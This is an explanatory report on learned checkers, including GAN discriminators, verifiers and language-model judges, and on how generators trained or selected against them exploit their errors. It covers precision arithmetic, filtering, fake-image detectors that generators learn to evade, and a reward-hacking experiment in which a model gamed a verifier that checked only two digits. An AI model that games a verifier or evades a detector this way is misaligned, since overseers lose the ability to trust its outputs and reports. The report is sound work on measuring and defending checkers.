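# Discriminators and verifiers as checks on AI outputs, and where they fail

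## What a learned checker is and how its errors are counted

A learned checker is a model trained to judge the output of another model, called the generator. The generator produces images, answers, programs or proofs, and the checker accepts, rejects or scores each one. Developers rely on checkers because generators produce far more than people can inspect, and because a checker's verdicts can be used to train a generator as well as to screen its outputs. But checkers make errors, and a generator that gets enough attempts or enough training against a checker tends to produce outputs that the checker misjudges. Researchers have met this problem in image generators since 2017 and in language models up to 2026. Each case raises the questions of why optimising against a checker uncovers its errors and what evidence would show that the checker is still reliable afterwards.

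Some checkers are not learned. A rule-based verifier consists of hand-written rules or tests, such as a program that compares a final number with an answer key. This report also covers rule-based verifiers because generators exploit their gaps in much the same way as those of learned checkers.

### Looking real and being correct

A checker can be a discriminator, which judges whether an output looks like real data, or a verifier, which judges whether it is correct. A discriminator is trained to tell a generator's outputs from real or human-made examples. The two judgments often differ, since a fluent essay can have every date wrong and a clumsy proof can be valid.

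Discriminators come from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator sees a mix of real and generated pictures and learns to tell them apart. The generator then changes so that more of its samples pass as real, the discriminator trains on the improved fakes, and the cycle repeats. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Normally, only the generator runs after training, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes. But an ideal discriminator's output would show how over- or under-represented a sample is among the generator's outputs, so it is tempting to keep the discriminator as a filter.

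Verifiers are a more varied group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts them by what they do with a response. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Execution-based checkers execute the response, for example by running a program on a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that read and judge the response. Among trained verifiers, discriminative ones give a verdict or score directly, while generative ones write an analysis first.

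### Counting the errors

A checker that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong output, called a false positive or accepted error, or reject a correct one, called a false negative. Counting either kind requires the ground truth, meaning the correct label of each output, known independently of the checker. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts.

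Precision depends on the generator as well as the checker. Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, t the rate at which the checker accepts correct outputs (its recall), and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A fraction p·t of all outputs is then both correct and accepted, and a fraction (1−p)·f is wrong and accepted, so

precision = p·t / (p·t + (1−p)·f)

If a generator succeeds at a hard task 1% of the time, 100 of every 10,000 outputs are correct and 9,900 are wrong. A checker with t = 99% and f = 1% accepts 99 of the correct outputs and 99 of the wrong ones. Half of what it accepts is therefore wrong, even though it judges 99% of all outputs correctly. If the generator succeeded half the time, the same checker would have a precision of 99%.

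*Odds Law* (2026) restates the formula in a form that is easier to remember, in which acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by 99, which makes them even. Acceptance guarantees that an output is correct only if the checker never accepts a wrong one. The derivation assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the generator, given whether the output is correct. This assumption is reasonable if the generator has had no exposure to the checker, but poor if it was trained to produce outputs the checker accepts.

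Measured values of t/f can be far below 99. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) pooled verdicts from eight language-model judges on candidate answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so t/f was about 1.8. Such a judge would raise the precision of a generator that is right half the time to only about 65%. Taking the majority of nine verdicts made the check slightly worse, because acceptance of wrong answers rose faster than acceptance of correct ones. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same voting cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting reduces random variation in the verdicts, but when judges accept a particular wrong answer more often than not, the majority accepts it even more often.

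The effect of rarity is just as clear when a checker is used to find errors instead of successes. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that flag invented citations in papers. If 2% of citations are invented, the benchmark's realistic rate for a publication venue, only about 16% of the best independent checker's flags would be correct, and the rest would fall on genuine references.

False negatives get less attention, but they can be severe. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote executable checkers for the work of AI agents. The checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, checkers written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the benchmark's attacks but also rejected 77% of the valid solutions. A low f alone doesn't show that a checker is good, since a checker that rejects everything has an f of zero.

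The values of t and f also depend on the generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as generators and checkers on nine benchmarks. If one keeps sampling until the checker accepts an answer, the accuracy of the result approaches the checker's precision, so the paper measures a checker's usefulness as its precision minus the generator's own accuracy. This gain was largest when the generator and checker came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more prone to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by models from the same family. Gupta and Joshi report an even stronger dependence on the generator. As the generators grew stronger, the share of wrong answers rejected by a verifier working without reference answers fell from 68% to 17%. A checker's static accuracy, meaning its accuracy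 on a fixed set of outputs that nobody optimised against it, therefore depends on those outputs and may not hold for others.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Using an imperfect model to check another makes sense if checking is easier than generating, a difference usually called the generation-verification gap. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where a puzzle takes many trials to solve but moments to check. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the difference lies in the effort of searching. A checker can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, but the search may take impossibly long. The P versus NP question in computer science is, roughly, whether clever algorithms can always avoid that search.

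This argument applies less widely than its popularity suggests. Problems in NP have solutions that are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder than generating. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. In Wei's everyday example, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can also make checking easier, as when an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out that when a checker can only judge quality approximately, selecting with it raises expected quality but guarantees nothing.

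Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this gap for language models in *Mind the Gap*. They had models score their own answers, kept the high-scoring ones and recorded how much average quality rose. If the scores are plain accept-or-reject verdicts, the rise is again precision minus p. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point at every model size. A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a given model to check. On small Sudoku grids, a textbook example of such a task, only the largest models gained anything. For one 72-billion-parameter model, filtering raised accuracy from about 9% to about 26%.

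A later result in *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) seems to conflict with the trivia result. Open models trained on invented facts learned to recognise a true statement before they could produce it, though the gap closed with more exposure to the fact. The choice of wrong answers probably explains part of the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false candidates, and they note that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". In the trivia test, each model judged mistakes it had just made, which were presumably plausible to it, and this is closer to what a checker faces in use.

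The gap can be missing for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, but the evidence is mixed. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described the missing gap as an obstacle, because models often declared flawed proofs valid. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), however, models judged the individual steps of their solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded, and average balanced accuracy (the mean of t and 1−f) ranged from about 77% to 88%.

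### Filtering, choosing and training

Even a sizeable gap on current outputs is weak evidence of the gap on future ones. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says a verifier should be sound, cheap to run and robust under optimisation, and argues that human raters, reward models (learned scorers of quality) and language-model judges all fail on robustness once the optimisation pressure is high enough. That is a broad claim, and the pressure on a checker depends on what people use it for.

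The mildest use is filtering, where the checker passes or blocks each output of a generator that has finished training. The generator doesn't adapt to the checker, so it makes the same mistakes it would have made without one, and f should stay the same as long as the outputs resemble those in the test.

A checker needs to be more reliable to choose among many outputs than to filter them. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours both good outputs and those the checker scores too high. Suppose one output in a thousand is wrong but triggers a flaw in the checker that earns it a near-perfect score. A filter would only occasionally pass such an output. Best-of-1,000 selection will usually draw at least one and may well pick it.

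A checker is under the most pressure when it supplies the training signal. In reinforcement learning, the generator, called the policy, receives a numerical reward for each output, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from an automatic verifier. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe for language models, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Typically, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the verifier marks each 0 or 1, and training favours the responses that score above the group's average. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same 1 as a correct answer, so it becomes more frequent and earns reward more often. A mistake that was rare at the start can come to dominate the policy's outputs.

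In reward hacking, the checker's score rises while true quality fails to keep pace or falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, demonstrated this with a small language model. The task was to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experimenters had planted the loophole and shown the model examples of its use beforehand, so the experiment shows how far hacking can go but not how often it arises unaided. Their more general mathematical result is that the record of prompts, responses and verdicts looks the same whether the accepted responses are right or wrong, so detecting accepted errors requires independent information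 about correctness.

Researchers often measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the original. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, and average this over outputs drawn from the new distribution. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed and large if the policy now favours outputs that used to be rare. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. This gives about 6 for n = 1,000 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning reaches much larger KL divergences, because each update starts from where the last one ended.

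Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and a large one can be irrelevant to the reward. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to over-optimise. We should expect more trouble from reinforcement learning because it keeps reinforcing whatever the checker accepts, not because its KL divergence is larger.

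The measure is more useful within one method, and developers often cap it to limit the pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how high the cap should be for a checker trained on pairwise comparisons of responses. They concluded that it should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much training data allows only a fixed amount of extra optimisation before over-optimisation becomes a risk.

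## A GAN discriminator used to filter the generator it trained

By the end of a GAN's training, the discriminator has judged many of the generator's outputs, which is a reason to use it as a filter. But the generator was trained to pass this particular discriminator, so the usual filtering assumption that the generator never adapted to its checker doesn't hold. Whether the discriminator can still catch bad outputs depends on what its score measures and how far training fell short of its ideal end.

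### What the score measures

Write G(z) for the output that the generator makes from random noise z, and D(x) for the discriminator's score, its estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues trained both networks on a single quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real examples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random noise

The discriminator is trained to maximise V by scoring real examples near 1 and generated ones near 0, while the generator is trained to minimise V. Early in training, the discriminator scores crude fakes so close to 0 that log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat, so the generator gets little gradient to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

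To find the ideal discriminator, freeze the generator and let D take any value at each x. Write p_data(x) for the density of x in the real data and p_gen(x) for its density among the generator's outputs. Each x then contributes to V the amount

p_data(x)·log D(x) + p_gen(x)·log(1 − D(x))

The slope of this expression with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting it to zero gives

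D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

and rearranging gives

D*(x) / (1 − D*(x)) = p_data(x) / p_gen(x)

The ideal discriminator's odds that x is real therefore equal the density ratio. A score of 0.8 means that x is four times as common in the real data as in the generator's outputs, and a score of 0.5 means that it is equally common in both.

This makes the score a poor measure of image quality. If a generator produces flawless images of golden retrievers ten times as often as they occur in the data, the ideal discriminator gives each one a score of 1/11, only because the generator produces too many of them.

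With the optimal discriminator D*, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. Every density ratio is then 1 and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample, so its score can't be used to choose between samples. A discriminator can be useful as a filter only if training stops before the generator reaches this point.

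In practice, the discriminator does hold useful information that the generator has not absorbed. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) suggest three possible reasons: the networks have limited capacity, developers may stop training too early, and modeling a distribution may be harder than noticing that a model of it is wrong. The third reason is the generation-verification gap applied to images.

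### From scores to an acceptance rule

Rejection sampling is an old statistical method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. Let M be the largest value that the density ratio takes for any output. The method keeps each output with probability

a(x) = p_data(x) / (M·p_gen(x))

The generator produces x at rate p_gen(x) and the filter keeps it with probability a(x), so kept copies of x appear at rate p_gen(x)·a(x) = p_data(x)/M. This rate is proportional to the real density, so the kept outputs follow the data distribution exactly. On average, the filter keeps one output in M.

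Discriminator Rejection Sampling calculates the density ratio from the discriminator's score. If M is 4, the filter always keeps an output with a score of 0.8 (a ratio of 4). It keeps a quarter of outputs with a score of 0.5 (a ratio of 1) and one in sixteen of those with a score of 0.2 (a ratio of 1/4). The flawless retrievers have a ratio of 1/10, so the filter keeps one in forty, which brings their tenfold surplus back to its proper share. A fixed cut-off at 0.5 would have removed all of them.

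The guarantee requires an ideal discriminator, a known M and a generator that at least occasionally produces everything found in the data. Real systems meet none of these conditions, so Azadi and colleagues built an approximate version:

1. They freeze the generator and keep training the discriminator until it stops improving on held-out data. The discriminator of their main image model had used a training loss whose scores don't convert to density ratios, so they added one layer on top and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.
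2. They score 10,000 generated outputs and take the highest ratio as M. If a later output exceeds it, they raise M.
3. They compute a(x) for each new output and draw a random number to decide whether to keep it.

On images, this procedure rejects almost everything. Among 20,000 generated samples, 98.9% had an acceptance probability below 0.0001. This happens because M comes from the most extreme output, and nearly all the others score far below it.

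Azadi and colleagues correct each acceptance probability, a, by converting it to odds, a/(1 − a), multiplying the odds by e^(−γ), and converting the result back to a probability. They choose one γ for each batch so that an output at a given percentile has a 50% chance of acceptance. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used the 80th percentile.

Suppose the output at that percentile started with an acceptance probability of 0.0001. The correction multiplies its odds by about 10,000, raising the probability to about 50%. An output that started at 0.001 rises to about 91%. The second output was ten times as likely to be kept as the first under the exact rule, but it is less than twice as likely after the correction. The correction makes the method fast enough to use, but the kept outputs no longer follow the data distribution exactly, even if the discriminator is perfect.

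### Gains on images, almost none on text

Azadi and colleagues first tested the filter on a toy problem, in which the real data are points in 25 small round clusters on a grid. They counted a generated point as good if it lay within four standard deviations of the centre of the nearest cluster. Across five trained GANs, filtering raised the share of good points from 70% to 90%, and the average number of clusters covered stayed at 24.8. The good points were still about twice as spread out as the real ones.

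They also compared this rule with a hard cut-off that accepted the same share of points. The cut-off reached 20 of the 25 clusters when the discriminator had received the extra training, but only 4 when it had not. The points in those 4 clusters were the best of any version, so a ranking based only on the share of good points would have put the worst filter first. The extra training also improved the version with random acceptance. A discriminator is evidently a better filter if it is trained further after the generator stops changing than if it is used straight after the two are trained together.

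On ImageNet, filtering improved the paper's best generator on two common measures. The Inception Score rises when a pretrained image classifier assigns each picture confidently to one category and the pictures together cover many categories. Filtering raised it from 62.36 to 76.08. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the classifier's internal features on generated and real pictures, and lower is better. It fell from 14.79 to 13.75 (7%) according to the abstract, or to 13.57 (8%) according to the results table.

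The gain in FID is much smaller than the 22% gain in Inception Score, but it is probably the better guide. The Inception Score is higher for pictures that are easy to classify, and it rates fifty different spaniels no higher than one spaniel repeated fifty times. Still, both measures come from a network that took no part in the GAN's training, so the gains don't just reflect the discriminator's own scores. The filter also accepted some errors, giving high acceptance probabilities to a small group of pictures that the classifier could not place in any category. Azadi and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect discriminator.

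A similar filter had almost no effect on text. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) trained a discriminator on a generator's sentences without updating the generator in response, then kept the sentences that scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold, which should trade variety for quality, changed both only slightly, even with the best discriminator from a search of 100 configurations. Changing the temperature, which controls how strongly a language model favours its most likely words, had a much larger effect. Caccia and colleagues advise against using the discriminator to get better samples.

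Unlike the image experiment, this one used a hard threshold and a discriminator that had never taken part in training the generator. A hard threshold would explain a loss of variety, but not the lack of a substantial gain in quality. More likely, the discriminator's scores carried little information about which sentences were better, though the experiment does not show why. The success on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator will work as a filter for other kinds of output.

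### Missing variety

Rejection can only remove some of a generator's outputs, so if the generator never draws a cat, filtering won't add one. The discriminator may not reveal the omission either. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect that a generator has little variety, even though such a generator is far from the real distribution.

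Let p now stand for the number of parameters in the discriminator, meaning the numbers that training adjusts. Two distributions are indistinguishable if no discriminator of that size gives them average scores that differ by more than ε. Suppose a generator only repeats about p/ε² examples drawn from the real data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With high probability, no discriminator with p parameters can distinguish this generator from the full data distribution.

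The proof uses the fact that, for any one discriminator, the average score over a large sample is close to the average over the whole distribution. Only a limited number of substantially different discriminators can be built with p parameters, so a sample of about p/ε² is large enough for the averages to be close for all of them at once. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

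For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million. The theorem gives a number of distinct outputs that is enough to fool the discriminator, but a generator may need fewer, so the large figure does not guarantee variety.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether trained GANs have this problem. They used the birthday paradox, which is that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator has N equally likely outputs, a sample of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of images, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected them by eye.

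For two GANs trained on photographs of celebrities, a batch of about 400 generated faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that each could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, compared with more than 200,000 photographs in the training set. A third design needed batches of about 1,000, which suggests around a million distinct faces. For a GAN that generated small pictures in ten categories, finding a duplicate took a batch of 50 for cars and 500 for aeroplanes. The duplicated pictures in that experiment were not copies of training images, so the generator had not simply memorised its data.

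The test can mislead if a generator produces one picture very often but otherwise produces highly varied ones. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would itself be a training failure.

They also trained GANs with eight discriminator sizes, keeping the other settings fixed. Diversity rose roughly in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. This fits the theorem, but they call it a crude first test, and it covered only one type of network.

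A bigger discriminator may not fully solve the problem. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some fairly small generators produce distributions far from the real one, yet no discriminator of practical size can detect the difference. This covers discriminators whose size grows polynomially with the problem and whose scores don't change too abruptly. The result doesn't show that training tends to find such generators.

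A tester who checks outputs one at a time will also miss a lack of variety, since each picture may look fine. Detecting it requires examining outputs in batches, as the birthday test does.

### Forgetting what bad outputs look like

D* depends only on the densities of the data and the current generator. For an output that neither ever produces, both densities are zero and every score is equally good. Once the generator stops making a certain mistake, training therefore no longer rewards the discriminator for recognising it.

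Neural networks tend to lose abilities that training no longer exercises, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) describes this in GANs. The discriminator trains on the latest fakes and loses its ability to recognise older ones, so the generator can go back to producing them, and the two networks may cycle without settling. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that the discriminator forgets even when the real data stay the same. It forgets more when the generator's successive output distributions differ more.

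A user who wants to keep the discriminator after training has a particular reason to worry about this. Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts*, worked with networks that outline organs in medical scans. The generator draws the outline, called a mask, and the discriminator learns to tell generated masks from those in the training data. Late in training the generated masks look real, so the discriminator sees realistic masks with the label "real" half the time and "fake" the other half. Valvano and colleagues describe three ways in which it can then collapse:

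- It gives a neutral score to the masks it now sees, but can still recognise an unrealistic one.
- It gives every mask a neutral score because it has forgotten what unrealistic masks look like.
- It memorises the real masks from the training set and calls everything else fake.

A discriminator remains usable if it can still recognise unrealistic masks. If it has forgotten them, it can't tell good masks from bad, and if it has memorised the training set, it rejects correct masks it has not seen before. A usable discriminator and one that has forgotten unrealistic masks both give neutral scores to the generator's current output, so a tester has to use deliberately bad masks to tell the two apart.

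As a remedy based on the same idea, Valvano and colleagues also showed the discriminator corrupted copies of real masks, labelled as fake, throughout training. They made these copies, which they call fake anchors, by swapping square patches within a mask and adding noise. On one set of heart scans, the anchors raised the generator's Dice score (overlap with the correct mask, here on a scale of 0 to 100) from 72.8 to 74.2. Either method alone gave less than half of that gain.

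They then used the discriminator on new scans, to guide corrections rather than to filter outputs. For each scan, they adjusted a few layers at the generator's input until the discriminator rated the mask as more realistic. This raised the score on the heart scans from 74.2 to 75.0. Across five test settings, the average gain ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

These corrections put more optimization pressure on the discriminator than filtering does, because the generator adapts to it on every scan. In an earlier version of the work, *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators!* (2021), more than about 100 adjustments per scan made the masks worse, and the team settled on 50. The later version stops when the discriminator's rating of the mask no longer improves. This limits the computation, but the decision to stop relying on the discriminator still depends on the discriminator's own output.

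Even a discriminator that forgot nothing would miss some errors, because its only input is the mask. Without the scan, it can't detect when a realistic mask is wrong for the patient. In a few cases, the corrections made such a mask worse.

Another way to prevent forgetting is to replay old outputs. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains a discriminator alongside a language model, draws half of the generated examples from recent outputs and half from a random sample of all eligible outputs so far. Replay trains the discriminator on mistakes the generator has made. Artificial corruption can add mistakes the generator never made, but these may not resemble the errors that occur in use.

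### Later versions of the filter

Azadi and colleagues chose their correction for low acceptance rates because it was simple. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2024) derives the best rule for a fixed budget, meaning the average number of outputs a user can generate for each one kept. The rule multiplies every acceptance probability by the same constant and caps the result at 1. In the example with M = 4, a constant of 2 would keep outputs with a ratio of 1 half the time and keep every output with a ratio of 2 or more. Outputs below the cap keep their correct proportions to one another. The proof assumes that the density ratios are known, so the method still depends on a good discriminator.

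On the 25 clusters, with about 40% of points accepted, the new rule gave 92.5% good points, compared with 89.9% for Discriminator Rejection Sampling and 55.8% for the unfiltered generator. Filtering with either rule therefore gave most of the improvement. Two methods that adjust each output to raise its score gained less than three percentage points when limited to three adjustments.

Verine and colleagues also trained generators to account for the filter. If a filter will remove many of the bad outputs, a generator can make more of them in order to cover a wider range of images. With the same training loss and the same filter applied at the end, this change reduced FID from 6.3 to 5.4 on celebrity faces and from 11.2 to 9.0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, however, a generator trained with a more common loss and without accounting for the filter did slightly better,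 at 8.4.

Researchers have also applied this filtering to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. These models have no discriminator, so researchers train one. Verine and colleagues filtered finished images from a strong diffusion model and reduced its FID from 1.97 to 1.58 by rejecting half of them. Rejecting three quarters reduced it only to 1.57. *Diffusion Rejection Sampling* (2024) instead accepts or rejects at each denoising step, using a discriminator that accounts for the current noise level.

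A related method uses the discriminator's estimate of the density ratio to steer each generation step instead of rejecting samples. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a discriminator of limited capacity estimates this ratio imperfectly, and that the usual training loss, which rewards telling real from generated images, may not be the best one for improving the images.

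Recent uses in statistics differ in how far they trust the discriminator's estimate. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses a discriminator to correct approximate probability distributions, and found that this worked without fully training the discriminator at every update. *Learning Discriminators for Resampling in the Ensemble Gaussian Mixture Filter* (2026) uses one to discard physically impossible states when tracking a system from uncertain measurements. It suggests accepting a small share of the states that the discriminator rejects, in case the discriminator is wrong.

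## Fake-image detectors trained separately, then trained against

A generator that can fool its own discriminator often can't fool other networks. An ordinary image classifier trained to separate a finished, frozen GAN's images from real ones can succeed almost every time, even when people see no difference. Training against the discriminator must therefore have left consistent flaws in the images. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, call these flaws knowledge gaps.

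Part of the explanation is that a discriminator has limited capacity and trains on a generator that keeps changing, whereas the classifier trains on a fixed one. But the classifier can also recognise images from other GANs of the same design that started from different random weights. These GANs must therefore share many of their flaws, which can't be due to chance differences between training runs.

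A developer could add such a classifier to the generator's training, so that the generator learns to avoid the flaws the classifier detects. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, tried this with a GAN that generates faces. They fine-tuned the generator until the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65% (guessing would give 50%). A second classifier trained on the fine-tuned generator's images could detect them, and it relied less on the background and more on facial features. They fine-tuned only one generator, so the experiment couldn't show whether others would have developed the same new flaws.

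### Training populations of generators

Pathak and Dufour repeated the exercise with many generators and several rounds. Each round had two stages:

1. They trained a pool of GANs, each from its own random starting weights.
2. They froze the generators and trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. The generated images came from only some of the generators, which left the others for testing.

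From the second round on, each new generator had to fool its own discriminator and also one frozen classifier from every earlier round. Its training maximised

log D(G(z)) + φ·[log C₁(G(z)) + … + log Cₖ(G(z))]

Here k is the number of earlier rounds, and Cⱼ(x) is the round-j classifier's estimate of the probability that x is real. The weight φ sets how much the classifiers count relative to the discriminator. Pathak and Dufour tested whether a generator had learned to fool classifiers in general by using held-out classifiers that were not used in its training and had been trained on a different set of generators.

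They used a small setting, in which a simple GAN design called DCGAN produced handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and a large one, in which the much more capable StyleGAN2 produced faces of 256 by 256 pixels. The face classifiers used three standard designs: ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, with more than 20 million parameters each, and MobileNetV2, with 2.3 million. Training one StyleGAN2 took about a week on eight graphics processors.

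In the first round, a digit classifier trained on a single DCGAN worked well on the others. A face classifier needed images from several StyleGAN2s before it worked reliably on new ones, presumably because each generator has its own flaws as well as shared ones. Pathak and Dufour settled on three generators per digit classifier and 15 per face classifier.

### StyleGAN2 escapes and DCGAN collapses

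StyleGAN2 learned to fool the classifiers early in its training, with the weight φ at 0.001. Held-out ResNet-50 classifiers recognised 5% of the new generators' images as fake, while still classifying at least 98% of real photographs correctly. The faces looked no worse. Since such a small weight was enough, the generator could evidently avoid the old flaws with very little trade-off.

DCGAN could not do the same. Pathak and Dufour tried values of φ from 0.01 to 1,000,000. At high values the generator fooled the classifier it was trained against but not held-out ones, and its images degraded badly. With φ at 0.1 it still drew varied digits, but at 1 it drew rows of near-identical strokes. A small generator may have few ways to draw digits that satisfy both networks. But the two settings also differ in their images and classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show that the generator's capacity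 is the cause.

How well a generator trained to fool one classifier also fooled others depended on their design. Generators trained against one ResNet-50 fooled practically all other ResNet-50s, but Inception-v3 classifiers still caught 51% of their images on average, and MobileNetV2 classifiers caught 31%. Pathak and Dufour conclude that the larger designs learn largely distinct sets of flaws. That seems too strong, because the Inception-v3 classifiers were extremely accurate before this training and missed about half of the fakes after it. A checker of a different design gives some protection against a generator trained to fool another, but much less than its original accuracy would suggest.

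Even MobileNetV2 classifiers differed from one another. Pathak and Dufour trained ten of them, then trained one generator against each, and found that the classifiers fell into groups. A generator that fooled one of the six classifiers in the largest group generally fooled the other five. But each of those six caught at least 98% of the images from generators trained against either of two classifiers outside the group. Training a generator against several MobileNetV2 classifiers at once made it better at fooling new ones. Pathak and Dufour suggest that a small classifier can learn only some of the available flaws because of its size, so two small classifiers may learn different ones. They tested only three designs, so this remains a hypothesis.

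Keeping the deployed checker private, so that nobody can train a generator against it, may not protect it. The ResNet-50 result suggests that if an attacker can train a similar classifier on similar images, whatever fools that classifier will often fool the deployed checker too.

### New flaws, shared again

Pathak and Dufour ran five rounds with StyleGAN2 and ResNet-50. The table shows the percentage of generated images that each round's classifiers detected. These images came from generators that had supplied none of the classifiers' training images. The last row shows the generators' average FID (lower is better).

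| Classifiers from | Round 1 generators | Round 2 generators | Round 3 generators | Round 4 generators | Round 5 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Round 2 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Round 3 | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Round 4 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 5 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |
| *Average FID* | *36.98* | *36.62* | *36.67* | *36.39* | *36.83* |

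The diagonal shows that a fresh classifier could find the new flaws in every round. It learned them from 15 generators and then recognised images from other generators in the same round. The generators had never interacted, so avoiding one set of flaws must have led them all to similar new ones. Pathak and Dufour describe this as an order of preference among flaws. Detection fell to 85.8% by the fifth round, which may mean that the generators were starting to diverge, though results varied considerably between trials in that round.

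A fixed checker does very badly in this experiment. The round 1 classifiers detected 99.3% of the first generators' images but only 2.8% of the next generators' images. FID hardly changed, so the new images were no more realistic by this measure and only had different flaws. The classifiers' high accuracy on the first generators' images did not predict this drop in detection.

Retraining restores detection, but only after the checker's developer has samples from the new generators. Retrained classifiers can also miss older fakes. The round 5 classifiers caught fewer than 1% of images from the original generators, which any round 1 classifier would have flagged. This happened because each classifier started from scratch and trained only on images from its own round. A generator could therefore evade the round 5 classifiers by going back to its original behaviour.

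When Pathak and Dufour trained each generator against only the latest classifier, the generators alternated between two sets of flaws. Each round's generator fooled the classifier from the round before but not the one from two rounds before. Keeping every old classifier in use would catch generators that return to old flaws, but it would also flag more real images as fake. Each classifier in the table may wrongly flag up to 5% of real images. If their mistakes were independent, five classifiers together could wrongly flag up to 23%.

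The alternative is to train one detector on old and new fakes together. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, did this with Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. They added a small set of weights to the generator and trained them so that a detector would score its images as real, with a penalty for images that strayed far from the original generator's. Then they retrained the detector on real images, ordinary fakes and the new, harder ones. The first round raised balanced accuracy by an average of 14.6% across seven benchmarks, and the next two rounds added 1.3% and 0.7%.

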